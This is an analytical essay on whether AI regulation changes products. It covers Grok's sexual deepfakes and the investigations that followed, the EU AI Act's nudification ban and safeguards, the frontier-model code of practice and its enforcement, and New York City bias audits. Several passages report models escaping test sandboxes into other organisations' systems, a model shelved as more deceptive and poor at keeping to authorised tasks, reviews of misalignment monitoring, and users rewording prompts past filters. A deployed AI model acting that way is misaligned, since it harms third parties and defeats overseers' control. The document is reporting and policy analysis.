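X first responded at the start of January with a statement, quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), that threatened consequences for "anyone using or prompting Grok to make illegal content". In the safety engineers' order, this counts only as a warning, and it did not change the image generator. About a week later, X limited Grok's image generation on the platform to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of people who could misuse the feature, but subscribers could still use it to digitally undress strangers.

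In mid-January 2026, X made its first promise to change what Grok would refuse. *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (IT Brief UK, 16 January 2026) reports that X said the tool would stop "undressing" images of real people in jurisdictions where this is illegal. Such a refusal is a design change if it works. A restriction that depends on the user's location also suggests a filter around the model, since xAI is unlikely to train a separate model for each country. The model itself could probably still produce the images.

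The fix left gaps in the safeguards. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites findings reported by Reuters that Grok was still generating sexualised images on request, even when users said that the people shown had not consented. Those requests should have been easy to refuse, because the users had stated the fact that made them unacceptable. Someone would have to repeat the December count with the same method to learn how far the safeguards had reduced the number of images.

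### The investigations

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, was the first to act, opening an investigation into X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act 2023. SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026) reports that Ofcom's questions include whether X had assessed the risk of people in the UK seeing illegal content, and whether it had updated that assessment before making significant changes to the service. X faced a maximum fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and a possible ban in the UK.

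By 14 October, Ofcom was deciding whether X had met its duties. Ofcom must send a company a provisional decision and consider its response before making a final one. During the investigation, Ofcom had found that some users who had not verified their age could still see pornography on X. X changed its systems to block it for them, and Ofcom narrowed the investigation to illegal content and complaints while continuing to monitor the age checks. The change affects who can view pornography on X but does not affect what Grok will generate.

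The European Commission opened its case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, on 26 January (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026) identifies the grounds as Articles 34 and 35, which require X to assess and mitigate the systemic risks of its service. The Commission had already ordered X to preserve documents about Grok until the end of 2026. According to Creatives Unite's *The Commission Opens Official Probe Into X Over AI Chatbot's Role*, the Commission will also examine whether the restrictions X introduced after the criticism were adequate and timely.

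Two data protection authorities then opened investigations in February, since an altered photograph of a real person is personal data. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office is investigating X and xAI. The Irish Data Protection Commission's inquiry covers several GDPR provisions, including the older by-design duty in Article 25, so it could settle whether that duty extends to what an image generator produces.

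| Authority | Opened (2026) | Legal ground | Last known state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofcom | 12 January | Online Safety Act: risk assessment, illegal content, complaints | Deciding whether X complied (October) |
| European Commission | 26 January | Digital Services Act, Articles 34 and 35 | Formal investigation opened |
| UK Information Commissioner's Office | 3 February | UK data protection law, including built-in safeguards | Formal investigation opened |
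| Irish Data Protection Commission | 17 February | GDPR, including Article 25 | Formal inquiry opened |

### Article 5(1)(ba) and (bb)

The Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in late 2025, before the scandal. During the negotiations, lawmakers added a ban on sexual deepfake tools, which The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) calls the "so-called 'Grok amendment'". Parliament and Council reached political agreement on 7 May, according to the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026).

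The ban adds two points to Article 5, the Act's list of prohibited practices. Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person engaged in sexually explicit activities, without the person's explicit consent. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reproduces the text. Point (bb) also covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, where consent is no defence. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than twice the ceiling for breaches of the high-risk duties.

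Recital 12 explains how far a provider's responsibility goes. Recitals do not bind on their own, but courts and authorities interpret the articles in their light. A provider may not put a system on the market in either of two cases:

- it intends the system to generate or manipulate the prohibited material;
- such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably.

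A website that advertises undressing strangers falls under the first case. Grok would have to be judged under the second, because it is a general tool that users used for this purpose. The provider of a general tool may still develop a model that can generate such images, provided it builds in adequate safeguards before releasing the system.

Deployers break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of creating the material. A design studio that uses a poorly protected image generator for furniture catalogues therefore does not break the ban, even if the provider does. The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes personal, non-professional use, so a person who uses AI at home to make a fake nude image of a classmate from a photograph is a matter for criminal law.

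The ban in point (ba) does not cover realistic pictures of partly undressed people if their intimate parts are hidden and no explicit activity is shown. Many of the "minimal attire" images that AI Forensics counted could therefore fall outside it, such as a photograph of a politician altered to put her in a bikini. Other laws may still prohibit such a picture, but a provider could comply fully with point (ba) and continue to offer much of what people objected to in the January scandal.

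### The safeguards that recital 12 names

Recital 12 gives examples of safeguards a provider could build. They apply at different stages, from training data to victims' complaints, and some no longer apply once a user runs the model on their own computer.

| Safeguard | How it works | Main weakness | In a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data cleaning | The developer removes sexual or abusive images before training | The model may still combine what it learned from other images | Remains |
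| Refusal training | The developer trains the model to decline certain requests | Users reword the request | Remains, but further training can undo it |
| Prompt guardrails | Software checks the request before the model acts on it | Users describe the picture indirectly | Users can usually remove it |
| Output classification and filtering | A second model checks the finished image and blocks it | It misses some images and blocks some harmless ones | Users can usually remove it |
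| Abuse detection | The service looks for repeated attempts from an account | It needs records of what users do | Absent |
| Notice and action | People report an image or a trick, and the provider responds | It often starts after the harm | Absent, or too late for existing copies |

Data cleaning and refusal training are closest to the first step of the engineering order because they change the model itself. Filters are more like the guard on a press. The recital does not rank these measures, so a provider may rely mainly on filters if they work.

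No filter can determine from a picture whether the person in it has consented. A provider could avoid the problem by refusing to produce realistic nudity from any uploaded photograph, but this would also block some lawful uses, such as medical simulations and clothing try-on tools where the person shown has agreed to any nudity. Systems intended for intimate images need a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent, and a box ticked by the uploader is not enough because it records only the uploader's claim.

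### When a safeguard is adequate

To be adequate, a safeguard must align with state-of-the-art measures and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the prohibited output. The provider must take into account foreseeable misuse, including attempts to bypass the safeguard without significant technical modification. The measures must also be reasonable for the specific system.

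Suppose a company runs an image editor on its own website. To test it, the company recruits 100 adult volunteers who agree to the use of their photographs, then submits 1,000 undressing requests, some of them disguised, with ten for each volunteer. Without safeguards, 400 of the requests produce a prohibited image. With a prompt check and an output filter, four do. The company has cut the rate by 99% and can show this with its test log.

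The recital gives no number, so it is unclear whether four failures in 1,000 requests are few enough. At that rate, 100,000 similar requests a day would produce 400 images. It also matters which requests succeeded, because users will share a phrase that works every time, whereas random failures are hard to exploit. The provider must correct misuse that it observes or that others report, and a hosted service can do this for all its users at once. A company that passed its launch test could therefore later breach the rules by ignoring a known way around its safeguards. According to the recital, providers who keep effective control of a system, for example through a website, could also offer ways to track and report misuse.

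Anyone can download and run the numerical parameters of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot monitor what users do or withdraw their copies. If the only protection is a filter in a separate file that a user can switch off by deleting one line of code, the developer would struggle to call it adequate, because deleting a line is hardly a significant technical modification. The developer has a much better argument if users have to retrain the model on thousands of sexual images to restore its ability to generate them. The test therefore gives developers of open models a reason to focus on cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse before release.

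The duty to correct a system after release is lighter, because what is reasonable depends partly on how the provider distributed it. The recital specifically mentions open-source releases. A developer might publish a corrected version and ask hosting sites to remove the old one. It is sensible to allow for what the developer can do, but this also makes the duty weaker for the releases that are hardest to correct.

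It can also be unclear who the provider is. The ban applies to AI systems, and under the AI Act a model becomes one only when other components, such as a user interface, are added. The developer of a bare model could argue that responsibility starts with whoever builds an undressing website around it. That operator is plainly covered, but may be anonymous and abroad. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) recommended that the new rules also cover the misuse of open-weight models and "gateway" sites, which link a named person's biography or portrait to an undressing app. They found 22 members of the European Parliament featured on such sites. A gateway that only links to an app does not supply an AI system.

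### Why this is easier to test than "appropriate measures"

Under Article 25 of the GDPR, an authority must first decide which data protection principle is at stake and how the product should protect it. Article 9 of the AI Act leaves much of that judgement to the provider. Recital 12 names the specific failure, so a tester can send a request and check whether the resulting picture shows an identifiable person's intimate parts. Under the state-of-the-art requirement, if a rival's product refuses a set of 1,000 requests and the provider's product does not, the provider has to explain why.

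"Reasonable" and "sufficiently" are as open to interpretation as "appropriate", and lawyers will argue about them. But the dispute would be about a measured failure rate, and a policy document would not be enough to win it.

Testing these sites is legally risky because an outsider who uploads a stranger's photograph to see whether a site will undress it may create the kind of image the law is meant to prevent. For child abuse material, evaluators can rely on an exception only where national law gives them a defence. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, an investigation with Benjamin Shultz for Indicator, avoided the problem by using an AI-generated picture of a person who does not exist. The ban does not cover pictures of people who aren't real, so this test can show that a site does not block nudity in general, but not that it broke the law. The two journalists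 propose that regulators either get full access to how the sites process uploaded images or set up a legally protected test using real photographs that people donate.

### Around 2 December 2026

On the morning the ban began to apply, Mantzarlis and Shultz found that nine of the ten most visited undressing sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy. The ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide. Their main response to the law appeared to be checkboxes and pop-up warnings asking users to confirm they had consent. None of the ten sites tested rejected the artificial picture because of its content. Eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. At least two sent photographs to a model they labelled Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

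NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that the tenth site, governed by Estonian law, appeared to have gone offline. That would be a withdrawal, although the operator's reasons are unknown. On the other sites, a checkbox is closer to documentation than to a design change, because the system does the same thing once the user ticks it.

The European Commission started with the companies through which people find these tools. Its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announced formal requests for information under the Digital Services Act to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about how they assess and limit the spread of undressing apps. The Commission published draft guidelines on the ban the same day, with comments open until 8 January 2027, so the ban applied to providers before they had final guidance.

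National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement. In late November, 81 members of the European Parliament complained that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for it. Belgium had not scheduled a vote on its draft law.

The Commission is responsible for Grok itself if it counts as embedded in a very large platform. Under recital 32 in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the first step is then to examine the risk assessment, mitigation measures and audit that the Digital Services Act already requires of the platform. The AI Office can still investigate separately. Officials can test compliance with the rule by prompting the system, and they would lose much of that advantage if they relied only on the platform's documents.

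### What moved the engineering

The AI Act's ban cannot explain the January changes to Grok, because lawmakers agreed on it almost four months later. Publicity came first, and X initially responded by threatening users. X did not promise that Grok would refuse such requests until Ofcom had opened its investigation, the British government had criticised the company and a UK ban had become possible. Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) also mentions regulatory action in Malaysia and Indonesia. These pressures arrived within about two weeks of each other, so their effects cannot be cleanly separated. The Commission opened its formal case after the promise, although X may have expected it.

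Still, X limited its promise to places where undressing people is illegal, which suggests that existing national law influenced at least where the product changed. Most plausibly, publicity made the matter urgent, and the prospect of fines or losing a market meant that merely warning users was not enough. Italy's restrictions on Replika and ChatGPT had worked in a similar way. The age checks on X are better evidence of an investigation's effect, because Ofcom identified a particular gap and X then closed it.

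Earlier deepfake laws give little reason to expect a statute alone to change products. Shultz (2026), in *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, searched for sexual deepfakes of 5,872 members of national parliaments in the EU and found that members in countries with laws on such deepfakes were no less exposed. The comparison is a weak test of those laws, because someone in one country can make a deepfake of a politician in another, and countries with a worse problem may legislate sooner. The laws Shultz discusses also mostly deal with images that already exist, while the new ban applies to the tool.

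The count of nine sites out of ten is discouraging, but it covers only the first day, before any authority could have completed a case. It may also understate the ban's effect, because the sample consisted of the most visited sites, and an operator that left the EU market in the summer, when the law was published, would probably have lost too much traffic to be included.

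## Developers of the most capable models: frameworks, reports and releases

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also guard against harms such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. These are much harder to test for than whether a website will undress the person in a photograph, which anyone with a test photograph can check within minutes. Article 55 of the AI Act sets out the developers' duties, but most of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice. The duties already apply, so the developers' conduct is evidence about rules in force.

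### From framework to release

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out ten commitments on safety and security. A developer that signs starts with a safety framework, which is its plan for testing models for severe risks and acting on the results. It must always consider four dangers:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
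- people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

For each danger, the developer defines risk tiers, which are measurable levels based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached. For example, a developer might set a tier at the point where a model could help a biology student produce a dangerous virus, and describe the protections it would need by then. The developer must also estimate when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far.

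The developer's testers must then try to draw out the model's full abilities, at least as skilfully as a plausible attacker would, and attack the safeguards to see whether they hold. They may need a version with few or no safeguards, because refusals can mask the model's abilities. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no more dangerous than one already assessed or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

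After the tests, the developer may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in the tests and for safeguards that fail. Otherwise, it must add protections and repeat the assessment, and if necessary hold back or withdraw the model.

By release, the developer must normally give the European Commission's AI Office a report on the model. In it, the developer explains why the risks are acceptable and what would invalidate that explanation. The developer also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can read some of what the model wrote instead of relying on the developer's summary. After release, the developer must report serious incidents. If the incident is a serious cybersecurity breach, it must do so within five days of learning that its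 model was involved.

### Which commitments require a mitigation

The ten commitments lead to different outcomes, and only some of them directly affect the model or the computers that run it.

| Commitment | What the developer does | Expected outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Framework | Writes, follows and updates its plan | Document, with a promise to act on it |
| 2–3. Identifying and analysing risks | Tests the model and estimates the risks | Process change |
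| 4. Deciding whether risks are acceptable | Proceeds only if they are | Withdrawal or further mitigation if they are not |
| 5. Safety mitigations | Adds safeguards that resist attack | Design change, or limits on access |
| 6. Security mitigations | Protects the model from theft and sabotage | Design change in the developer's own systems |
| 7. Model report | Reports to the AI Office | Document |
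| 8. Responsibilities | Assigns roles, staff and money | Process change |
| 9. Serious incidents | Tracks and reports them | Process change and document |
| 10. Further documentation | Keeps records; publishes summaries where necessary | Document |

Commitment 5 leaves the choice of safeguard as open as Article 55 does. Its examples range from cleaning the training data to limiting access to vetted users.

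Commitment 6 is much more concrete and lists encryption of at least 256 bits, a register of every device that stores the model's parameters, and isolated environments (sandboxes) that limit what a running model can reach. A developer may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. The commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one that anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

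Commitment 4 is the weakest point because each developer decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. The developer must justify its criteria, but it may express a risk estimate as a single word, such as "moderate". It may also use a model released before the code's publication as the safe reference for a later one. The older model need not have gone through the full assessment, as long as there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

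### Who signed

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Several of the others are small companies that the safety and security chapter may never affect. xAI signed only that chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

The European Commission explains that a developer that does not sign the code must still comply with Article 55 and demonstrate this by other means. Signing reduces paperwork and legal uncertainty, but following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Commission also accepted at the outset that signatories might need time to put some measures in place, especially for cybersecurity.

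Signing the code is therefore weak evidence that a product is safe. When developers identify risks, they must draw on a list of examples that includes child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. xAI signed in mid-2025, and by the end of the year Grok was generating images that undressed strangers at users' request. The code did not oblige xAI to classify this as a systemic risk, so the images do not prove a breach, but signing had evidently not led to adequate safeguards.

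### The AI Office's powers and staff

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model for its own evaluation, require mitigations, and restrict or recall a model. The office can fine a company merely for refusing an information request, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. An implementing regulation followed on 10 August. It covers the technical means of access, how independent experts are chosen, and the procedure for cases that may end in a fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

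According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" with developers and may use its formal powers where these are not enough. Such talks may well improve a model faster than a formal case would, but they leave little public evidence. A developer could strengthen a safeguard after a meeting with officials, and nobody outside would know why, or even that it had done so.

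Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's Executive Vice-President, told the European Parliament that the AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives a slightly lower figure, 36, for the unit that evaluates models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the office as significantly under-resourced and cites a recommendation by Pour Demain, a think tank, for at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the office, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The office should have enough people to read every model report closely, but repeating a developer's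 evaluations takes far more work, and developers release new models every few months.

### The first requests, August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

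Accounts differ slightly on which companies received which questions. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received questions about safety, security and how they train their models. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), citing a report by the news site Euractiv, says that copyright questions went to the 30-odd companies and security questions went only to selected developers of the most advanced models. Mätzler's description fits the second account better.

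The security questions covered:

- protection of models and physical infrastructure, including against theft by people or by other AI systems;
- the access that outside evaluators get, and what the developer did about their safety recommendations;
- monitoring of how people use a model after its release.

The question about recommendations is the most useful for telling whether a developer changed its design or only produced a document. To answer it well, a developer has to identify something an evaluator criticised and describe what its engineers did next, whereas it could answer a question about whether it has a monitoring policy by attaching the policy. The office would still need to examine the model or the developer's systems to verify either written answer.

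Virkkunen said that some developers got no security request because the Commission had recently been in close dialogue with them. The office may therefore still have had concerns about companies that got no request. The requests came soon after several hacking incidents involving AI models, but also three weeks after the office gained the power to send them, so it might have asked many of the same questions even without the incidents.

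### OpenAI, Anthropic and models under test

In two incidents disclosed in summer 2026, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The OpenAI models entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and the Anthropic model entered the systems of three organisations.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating both companies. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that they had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Contrary to Edelman's prediction, the office did not simply accept the companies' own account. However, it responded by asking for more information, and there is no public sign that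 it has tested a model or a sandbox itself.

Five days before the Euronews report, Virkkunen told the AI Act's scientific panel that the office was asking developers whether their models run in environments they cannot break out of. According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting that day on models escaping human control. The office's question is one of the easier ones to check under Article 55, because such an environment, or sandbox, is a design feature that an inspector can examine and attack.

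A failed sandbox still does not settle the legal question, because the code lists sandboxes as a way to reduce the risk that a model copies its own parameters out of secure storage. The organisations in these incidents needed protection from what the model did to them, which would have to come from the commitments on cyberattacks and loss of control. Those commitments give the developer more freedom to choose its measures.

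The larger dispute is whether the AI Act applied to the tests. The Act exempts research, and lawyers told Euronews that it may not cover models that escape while a developer is still testing them. But *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report in which people familiar with the matter said that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

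Both companies signed the code, which asks developers to assess and mitigate risks throughout a model's life, including during development before release. This makes it harder for them to claim they never expected to manage risks at that stage, but a voluntary code cannot extend the Act to activities that lawmakers exempted. According to Stan, one of the OpenAI models tested was the company's flagship. If that model was already on sale in the EU, it is harder to treat the test as exempt research before release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier Euractiv report that OpenAI had notified the EU of the Hugging Face incident under the AI Act. OpenAI may have done so only as a precaution, and under the code a notification is not an admission of wrongdoing.

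Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings that could open in December or January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. If proceedings open, the most important records will be those showing when each tested model went on sale in the EU and how the test environment was designed, along with any risk assessment made before the test. Dated engineering records would also help to explain later improvements. If either company rebuilt its sandboxes in July, the incidents are the most likely reason, since the AI Office could not yet compel either company to do so.

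### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a company can break the law by breaching its own commitments.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated as high-risk for cybersecurity. The group argued that the framework required safeguards to prevent the model from acting against its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also act on its own over long periods, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

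A campaign group's accusation does not establish a violation, and only California's attorney general can seek a penalty. But the dispute shows a drawback of enforcing a company's own promises. A detailed framework gives critics more to hold the developer to, so its lawyers may advise it to write a vaguer one. To resolve the dispute, an investigator would need the version of the framework in force on the release date and the engineers' assessment of how independently the model could act.

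### What the scorecards measure

Developers had already adopted or promised many of the code's measures before the code existed. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the measures in the code's third draft with leading developers' published commitments and practices, and found relevant passages from at least five companies for most of the measures. This suggests that the code is achievable, but it also makes a developer's framework or outside evaluation in 2026 poor evidence that the law had an effect, since the company may have promised the same thing in 2024.

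In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used public disclosures by 16 companies to score how well they had kept their commitments to the US government. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. On protecting model parameters from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

Those zeros may overstate the problem, because companies have good reasons not to publish details of their security. The AI Office can now demand those details in confidence, so it could find out how many of the zeros reflected missing protection rather than secrecy.

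Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that combined the best practice from all twelve would have scored 52%. The frameworks commonly lacked numerical limits on acceptable risk and clear conditions for pausing development. A low grade shows that a plan is weak or vague, but a company may act more or less carefully than its plan requires.

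Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that outsiders will struggle to judge developers' conduct as long as developers choose the criteria they report against. When OpenAI tested its GPT-6 Astra model for dangerous abilities, it counted refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the task. This was cautious because it tends to overstate the danger. OpenAI also reported that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but still released the model. It treated the model's underlying alignment (how far its aims match its developer's intentions) as the main safeguard. The code allows this if OpenAI can justify the remaining risk as acceptable.

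Her third example is Anthropic, which did not give the UK's AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release. Within days, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it. The code requires suitable independent evaluators but does not entitle any particular institute to test models, so neither decision was clearly a matter of legal duty. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points at which developers make such judgements, so it can compare their reasons.

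### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

On 20 October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published the most detailed outside examination of a developer's safety argument. *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* examines Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against human intentions.

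METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mostly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such a disaster, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed.

For a by-design duty, METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic's low risk estimate matters more than the agreement itself. If METR is right, the risk is low because current models have limited capabilities, and developers release more capable models several times a year. The estimate would then be weak evidence of how safe Anthropic's next models will be, unless the safeguards improve as well.

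METR also saw examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. This is direct evidence, from an organisation with unusual access, of a gap between a document and the system it describes. It covers only one developer, which let an outsider look, and other developers' monitoring could easily be worse.

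Company policy explains the review better than legal duty does. The code requires outside evaluators to test models, but it does not require a developer to let outsiders criticise its overall argument in public. Anthropic also has a reputation for caution to protect, and the summer's incident gave it a reason to seek outside scrutiny. Its agreement with METR would help to separate these motives, especially if the company signed it before July. A dated list of changes to the monitoring system would be the best record of whether the review changed anything.

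### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but then shelved it (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 28 September 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

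This is the clearest case here of a safety test stopping a product. It counts as withdrawal because OpenAI kept the model from the public and, as far as outsiders know, did not repair it. It is also strong evidence that the company's review process can have consequences, which is what Bamberger and Mulligan would look for. A delay costs a developer money and could end its lead, so OpenAI had little reason to announce one for show, although it may also have had commercial doubts about the model.

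OpenAI attributed the decision to its own standards. The law also gave it a reason, because the code allows a developer to proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable, and it lists deception as a possible source of loss of control. Public pressure was also high, two months after the Hugging Face incident and five weeks after the AI Office sent its first requests. Any of the three could have been enough to prompt the decision, and a company's standards may themselves reflect the law it expects to face.

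Signatories must send the AI Office a report only when they put a model on the market, so a shelved model leaves fewer documents than a released one. They must still keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments and show them to the office on request. OpenAI's record of this decision should show which test the model failed, when the company set the passing mark, and whether anyone cited the code. A passing mark set before 2025 would suggest that company policy led to the decision, while one introduced or tightened in August 2026 would point to the incidents or the new enforcement powers.

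OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The company has to explain in its report to the AI Office why it decided to proceed, so officials can compare that decision with the one in September. If GPT-6.2 passed the tests its predecessor failed, at the same passing mark, the September decision probably led to a safer model, but if OpenAI lowered the mark, the decision mainly led to a delay.

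## Audits and counts of who complied

Outsiders can follow the decisions of the few companies that develop models like GPT-6.2 one by one, but not those of the many thousands of employers that use hiring software. For employers, researchers and public auditors instead count how many complied. How much a count shows about the software depends on whether they counted posted documents, promises to improve or tests of a working system.

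### New York City's bias audit

New York City's Local Law 144 is the most closely studied example. Since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants for a job in the city must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city. These duties fall on the employer, although it usually rents the tool from a vendor.

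The auditor mainly calculates impact ratios. Suppose a tool screens 200 white applicants and advances 100, and screens 80 Black applicants and advances 30. The selection rates are 50% and 37.5%. The auditor divides each rate by the highest one, which gives white applicants a ratio of 1 and Black applicants a ratio of 0.75. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule.

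If the tool scores applicants instead of choosing who advances, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss a large disparity among the top scorers. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1 for both groups. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 18 of those are men, women's chance of an interview is one-ninth of men's.

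*Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, confirms that Local Law 144 doesn't require employers to take any specific action after an unfavourable audit, although other laws still prohibit discrimination. An employer could publish the ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool unchanged. The law requires employers to measure bias and publish the results, and lawmakers hoped this would push employers and vendors towards fairer tools.

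### 391 employers, 18 audits

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, counted how many employers had published anything. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched employers' websites as job seekers would, for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers then checked the findings and gave employers a chance to correct them.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
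|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The study therefore does not show that about 95% of employers broke the law. Two employers could use the same software and only one be covered. An employer could even leave the law's scope without changing the tool, by giving its score the same weight as a recruiter's view.

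Employers make this judgement themselves, and outsiders can't see how they made it. An employer with no visible audit might use no such tool, have never heard of the law, have decided that the law does not apply, or still be looking for an auditor. It might also have an audit that it prefers not to publish or that the students failed to find. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because the public cannot tell whether the lack of a visible audit is a breach.

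Of the 26 employers that answered follow-up emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them, which shows how much depends on its scope. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but not for New York jobs, in order to comply. This withdrawal is the clearest sign in the study that the law changed what an employer did.

Employers also have a reason to withhold bad results. The fine for a breach is at most $1,500 a day, or about $550,000 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help someone bring a much larger discrimination claim. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues analysed were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students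 began searching. The published ratios are therefore probably better than those of the tools in use, by an unknown amount.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for much longer and found 44 reports, covering 116 audits, published by early November 2024. Of these audits, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. This result conflicts less with the earlier one than it seems to, because one audit can contain a dozen or more ratios, so a small share of low ratios can be spread across a large share of audits. The later collection is also bigger.

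A more serious problem is that many applicants don't state their race or sex. This information was missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits, and for most applicants in several. In the example above, suppose the tool also screened 40 people who gave no race. If all 40 were Black and none advanced, the ratio for Black applicants would fall from 0.75 to 0.5. If all 40 were Black and all advanced, it would rise to 1.17. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the audits that disclosed enough data, and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. The worst case is unlikely, and the figure was 28% under the milder assumption that the missing applicants resembled the others.

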